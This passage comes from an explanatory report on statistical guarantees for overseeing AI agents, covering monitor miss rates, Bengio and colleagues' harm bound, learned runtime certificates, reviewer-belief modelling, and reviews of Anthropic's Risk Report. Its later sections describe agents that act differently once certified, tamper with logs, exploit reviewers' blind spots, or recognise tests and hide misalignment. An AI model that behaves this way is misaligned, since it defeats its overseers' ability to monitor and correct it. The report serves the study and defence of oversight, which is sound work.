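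estimated probability of a violation ≤ α − ρ

In the running example, the estimated joint probability is 0.2%. Under a limit of 0.5%, the overseer can afford a ρ of 0.3%.

Justifying such a small distance takes a lot of data. The example has four outcomes, since a run is either violating or compliant and the monitor either flags it or doesn't. If staff estimate these four probabilities from runs whose mode they know, then by a standard inequality they need about 313,000 runs to be 95% confident that the estimate is within 0.3%. They need so many because the set allows for errors of every kind, including one that puts all the misplaced probability on undetected violations.

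A set that covers only what the staff doubt is less restrictive. Suppose they are sure of the false-alarm rate but think the prior could be from 1% to 10% and the miss rate from 20% to 60%. The highest belief after one silence is then 6.6%. To get every belief in the set below 0.5%, the overseer needs seven independent silences instead of one. If it stops a run at the first flag, it stops 30% of compliant runs instead of 5%. The constraint still gives no protection if the truth lies outside the set.

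### The worst prior

Experts can often defend one statement about a prior but not a whole distribution. Suppose an expert will say only that they are 95% confident that a system fails in at most 0.1% of runs. Conservative Bayesian inference, developed by Bishop, Littlewood, Strigini and other researchers in software reliability, uses the prior that gives the most pessimistic answer among those consistent with that statement.

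Let p be the unknown failure rate. After n independent runs without a failure, the probability that the next run fails is

E[p(1 − p)ⁿ] ÷ E[(1 − p)ⁿ]

where E is the average over the prior. Before any tests, the worst prior puts 95% of the probability on a failure rate of 0.1% and the other 5% on a system that always fails. That gives 5.1%, the same figure as for the two-level statement discussed earlier.

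A system that always fails would fail its first test, so clean runs quickly make that prior less damaging. The worst case is 0.28% after 10 clean runs and 0.12% after 100. After 100 clean runs, the worst prior puts the 5% on a failure rate of about 1.1%, which is high enough to matter but low enough that the system would pass 100 tests fairly often.

But testing soon stops helping. However many clean runs the staff collect, the figure never falls below 0.1%, because the worst prior always keeps the remaining 95% of its probability at exactly that rate. To claim a lower figure, the expert has to defend a further statement, such as some confidence that the system never fails at all. The method also assumes that the expert's 95% is right and that staff notice every failure.

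### Harm under the true but unknown theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, look for a bound on harm that holds under the true model even though nobody knows which model is true. They compare the problem to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. That member could be outvoted, but the committee can never underestimate the true risk if it acts on the highest risk that any member predicts.

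In the formal version, each theory gives probabilities for the observations and for harm, and the system updates its belief over theories by Bayes' rule. It ranks the theories by their current probability. A theory belongs to the cautious set if it holds at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. The bound is

Pr(harm, under the true theory) ≤ the highest Pr(harm) under any theory in the cautious set

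If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, this holds at every step of the run at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof is short:

1. If the true theory generates the data, then 1 divided by its current probability does not rise on average.
2. By Ville's inequality, which also underlies the betting method for interventions, the true theory's probability therefore has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ times its prior.
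3. As long as its probability stays above that level, the true theory holds a share of more than α and belongs to the cautious set. The highest risk in the set is then at least as high as the true one.

The running example can serve as a test case, with its two modes as the two theories. As before, a violating agent has a 50% chance of doing harm within five steps, and a compliant one has a 0.1% chance. If δ = 5% and the violating mode has a prior of 1%, α must be just under 0.05%.

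| Evidence | Belief in a violation | Average risk | Cautious bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.60% | 50% |
| One silence | 0.21% | 0.21% | 50% |
| Two silences | 0.045% | 0.12% | 0.1% |

After two silences, the violating mode drops out of the cautious set and the bound falls from 50% to 0.1%. A violating agent would produce two silences 4% of the time, which is within the permitted 5%. The final bound is lower than the average risk because it excludes the violating mode, so an overseer shouldn't read it as the probability of harm.

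Bengio and colleagues prove two other bounds. The first is the highest product of a theory's probability and the risk it predicts, divided by δ times the true theory's prior probability. After one silence in the example, this gives 212%, which rules nothing out. The second applies when the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and uses only the theory with the highest such product. It holds once there is enough data, but the theorem does not give the amount.

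#### What the bound assumes

The bound is guaranteed only if the overseer gives the true theory a prior above zero. If the monitor misses 60% of violating runs, neither theory in the example is true. A violating agent would then produce two silences 36% of the time, far above the promised 5%. The overseer could add a third theory, a violating agent that the monitor misses 60% of the time, and split the 1% prior equally between the two violating theories. The bound would hold again, but would need seven silences instead of two to fall to 0.1%.

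*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a note on an online forum, objects mainly to this assumption. The bound guarantees nothing if the true theory is missing. Checking that the theory is present would mean checking that the system's model of the world is adequate wherever harm is concerned, which the note argues is the same safety problem the bound was meant to solve. The objection is strong for an agent that works on the open internet but weaker for a narrow tool, where engineers may be able to list everything that can happen.

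Bengio and colleagues offer a partial answer for independent data. If the true theory is missing, the belief settles on the theories that come closest to predicting the observations as well as the true theory would. This does not restore the bound, because a theory can predict ordinary observations well and still be wrong about rare harm. In the blog post *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio describes the requirement as a sufficiently broad prior. He expects the method to become safer with more computing power, since the estimated beliefs would come closer to the exact ones, but more computing power would not add a missing theory.

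Considering a broad set of theories can also make a guardrail reject too many actions. The paper's experiment used a simulated agent that chose among ten options and tried to earn a high reward. If a single reward exceeded a set level, the simulation "exploded" and ended. The agent considered 1,024 possible reward rules, all equally probable at the start, so limiting the chance of error to 5% would require an α below about 0.005%. In 10,000 simulated episodes per setting, guardrails with a very small α rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, they rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, the method did about as well as averaging the risk over all theories.

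Data may also not show what "harm" refers to. One theory may predict whether harm occurs and another whether the log records it, and their predictions agree until somebody tampers with the log. If α is small enough, both theories stay in the cautious set until then. The guardrail can then reject the first attempt at tampering, provided that tampering is harm under the first theory. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to turn a safety rule written in ordinary language into such a theory, and how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in a learned risk estimate.

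### Certificates learned from logs

When the possible states are few and visible in the log, the overseer can learn the set of plausible models from past runs. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, do this for agents that call tools:

1. Engineers choose a few true-or-false facts, such as "the agent has permission to write files". Each combination of facts is a state.
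2. For each state and type of tool call, they count which state came next in the logs. They fix the number of samples before looking at the data, since an agent's earlier results influence which calls it makes later.
3. Around each estimate they place a set of plausible distributions, using the inequality that gave the 313,000 runs above. If there are too few samples, the set contains every distribution over the possible next states.
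4. Working back from the last step, they compute the highest probability of harm that any agent and any plausible model could produce.
5. If the result is over the risk budget, they forbid one action after another until it fits.

One test of the method used a grid of 49 squares with an unsafe block in the middle, where the true risk could be calculated. For one fixed set of permitted actions, the certified risk fell from 0.189 with 3,000 logged episodes to 0.023 with 120,000. The true worst-case risk was 0.009 throughout, so the extra data brought the certified risk closer to the true risk without making the system safer. In that test, the method also forbade about half of all state-action pairs.

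The certificate holds with 95% confidence over the draw of the logs, on these assumptions:

- The chosen facts and the next action contain everything that affects what happens next.
- Engineers know every state that each tool call could lead to, though not how probable each one is.
- Harm is permanent once it occurs, and stopping is always possible and safe.
- The environment responds in the same way whichever agent makes the call, and stays the same after certification.

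Like the certified sets of Wan and colleagues, the certificate covers every agent that respects the filter, so it needs no prior and still holds if developers replace the model. A missing fact about the surroundings is still dangerous. Baheri and Wei show that if the next state depends on the rest of the history by up to η, measured as twice a total-variation distance, the certified risk rises by up to ηT ÷ 2 over T steps. An η of 0.01 therefore adds up to eight percentage points over 16 steps. They also test the logs for such dependence. The test detected it when they deliberately removed a relevant fact, but it cannot prove that the remaining facts are sufficient.

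In a simulated file system whose logs contained no harmful sequences, a filter that treated the estimated probabilities as exact certified a risk of zero, but an adversarial agent caused harm every time. The robust filter, which treated unseen actions as potentially harmful, forbade 4.2% of the combinations, and the adversary caused no harm. In a further test, six setups of small Qwen models and one scripted agent ran 1,050 episodes with the filter and had no unsafe outcomes. Without it, some were unsafe in more than 70% of episodes.

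### What a human reviewer believes

People can hold wrong beliefs too, and developers often train AI systems on human judgments. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Reviewers watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose to credit such feedback to what the reviewer believed had happened. They describe each output by the strength of certain features, and assume that the reviewer's score is

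score = Σ (believed strength of a feature) × (value the reviewer gives that feature)

The output's real value has the same form, but with the actual strengths instead of the believed ones. If developers know the believed strengths, they can try to infer the reviewer's values from the scores.

The table shows what a reviewer believes about five blocks of code in the paper's example. Block D also contains a security vulnerability that the reviewer does not notice.

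| Block | Vulnerability | Syntax errors | Simplicity | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The scores for blocks A to D alone don't show how the reviewer values vulnerabilities, because the reviewer believes that none of these blocks has one. A reviewer who hates vulnerabilities and one who likes them would give the same scores, so a system trained on those scores could learn to produce vulnerable code.

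Block E removes the ambiguity because the reviewer notices the vulnerability there. Suppose the reviewer gives D a score of 5 and E a score of −20. The reviewer believes the blocks differ only in the vulnerability, so its value is −25. Developers can then correct D's score from 5 to −20, even though the reviewer missed the vulnerability there.

In general, ambiguity remains if some change in the reviewer's values would alter the real value of an output without altering any of the scores. It disappears if the actual features of every possible output are a weighted sum of the features the reviewer believed the reviewed examples had. Prior knowledge about the reviewer's values can also resolve ambiguity that the scores leave.

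All this depends on knowing what the reviewer believed. Suppose developers have only blocks A to D and wrongly assume that the reviewer saw the vulnerability in D. Blocks A and C imply that validity is worth 5. Since D also scored 5, the developers would conclude that vulnerabilities do not matter to the reviewer.

Lang and Forré prove that a reviewer's beliefs need not be known exactly. A richer "covering" model is enough if it can represent every combination of values and scores that the true belief model allows, and if it leaves no ambiguity of its own. A richer model generally leaves more ambiguity, so it may need more examples. They suggest building one from the internal features of a large AI model, but have not tested this.

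### Systems that behave differently when assessed

An observation model measured during an assessment may stop being accurate afterwards. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) describes an adversary who can influence a system but waits to do so until the evaluator has issued a certificate. Until then, the evaluator's observations have the same distribution as they would for a system the adversary never influences, so no test can distinguish the two.

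Suppose the evaluator certifies untouched systems with probability at least 1 − γ, and certification allows H further runs without inspection. If the adversary can raise the violation rate from p to v, the expected number of extra violations can be at least

H × (v − p) × (1 − γ)

If the violation rate rises from 0% to 50% and the system has a 95% chance of being certified for 100 runs, the expected number of violations is 47.5. A stricter test does not reduce this number unless it also certifies fewer untouched systems. When Singh replayed recorded trials under a rule that adapted to the observed violation rate, the rule gave no false assurance because it certified none of the ten systems under attack, but it did not certify the untouched system either.

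The certificate can still correctly describe behaviour during the assessment. To say anything about later behaviour, the overseer has to keep observing and be able to withdraw permission. Singh tested this with simulated banking tasks and an adversary that knew the monitor's rule. Continued monitoring cut violations from 12.0 to 3.8 per series of 24 tasks. Part of the reduction came from completing fewer tasks, because the monitor stopped the average series after about 12. The violation rate per completed task also fell, from 50% to 31%. The monitor can act only after violations have occurred, so it does not protect against a single irreversible one.

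The adversary in these experiments was a separate controller instructed to cause violations, so the results do not measure how often a language model would behave this way on its own.

### A developer's own risk assessment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how much a real safety case depends on beliefs like these. It argues that catastrophic risk from misaligned models is low, partly because the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and partly because unknown, severe misalignment is very unlikely. It acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which would be an error in the observation model, and that some forms of misalignment may be harder to find than expected. It also claims that Anthropic has considered enough kinds of threat, and a missing state would undermine that claim.

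In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They found Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

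The reason for the agreement matters because limited capability, like a low prior, can keep the joint probability of a catastrophe low even if monitoring is poor, but only until the models become more capable. A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), concluded in November that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

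The October review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but made no redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.
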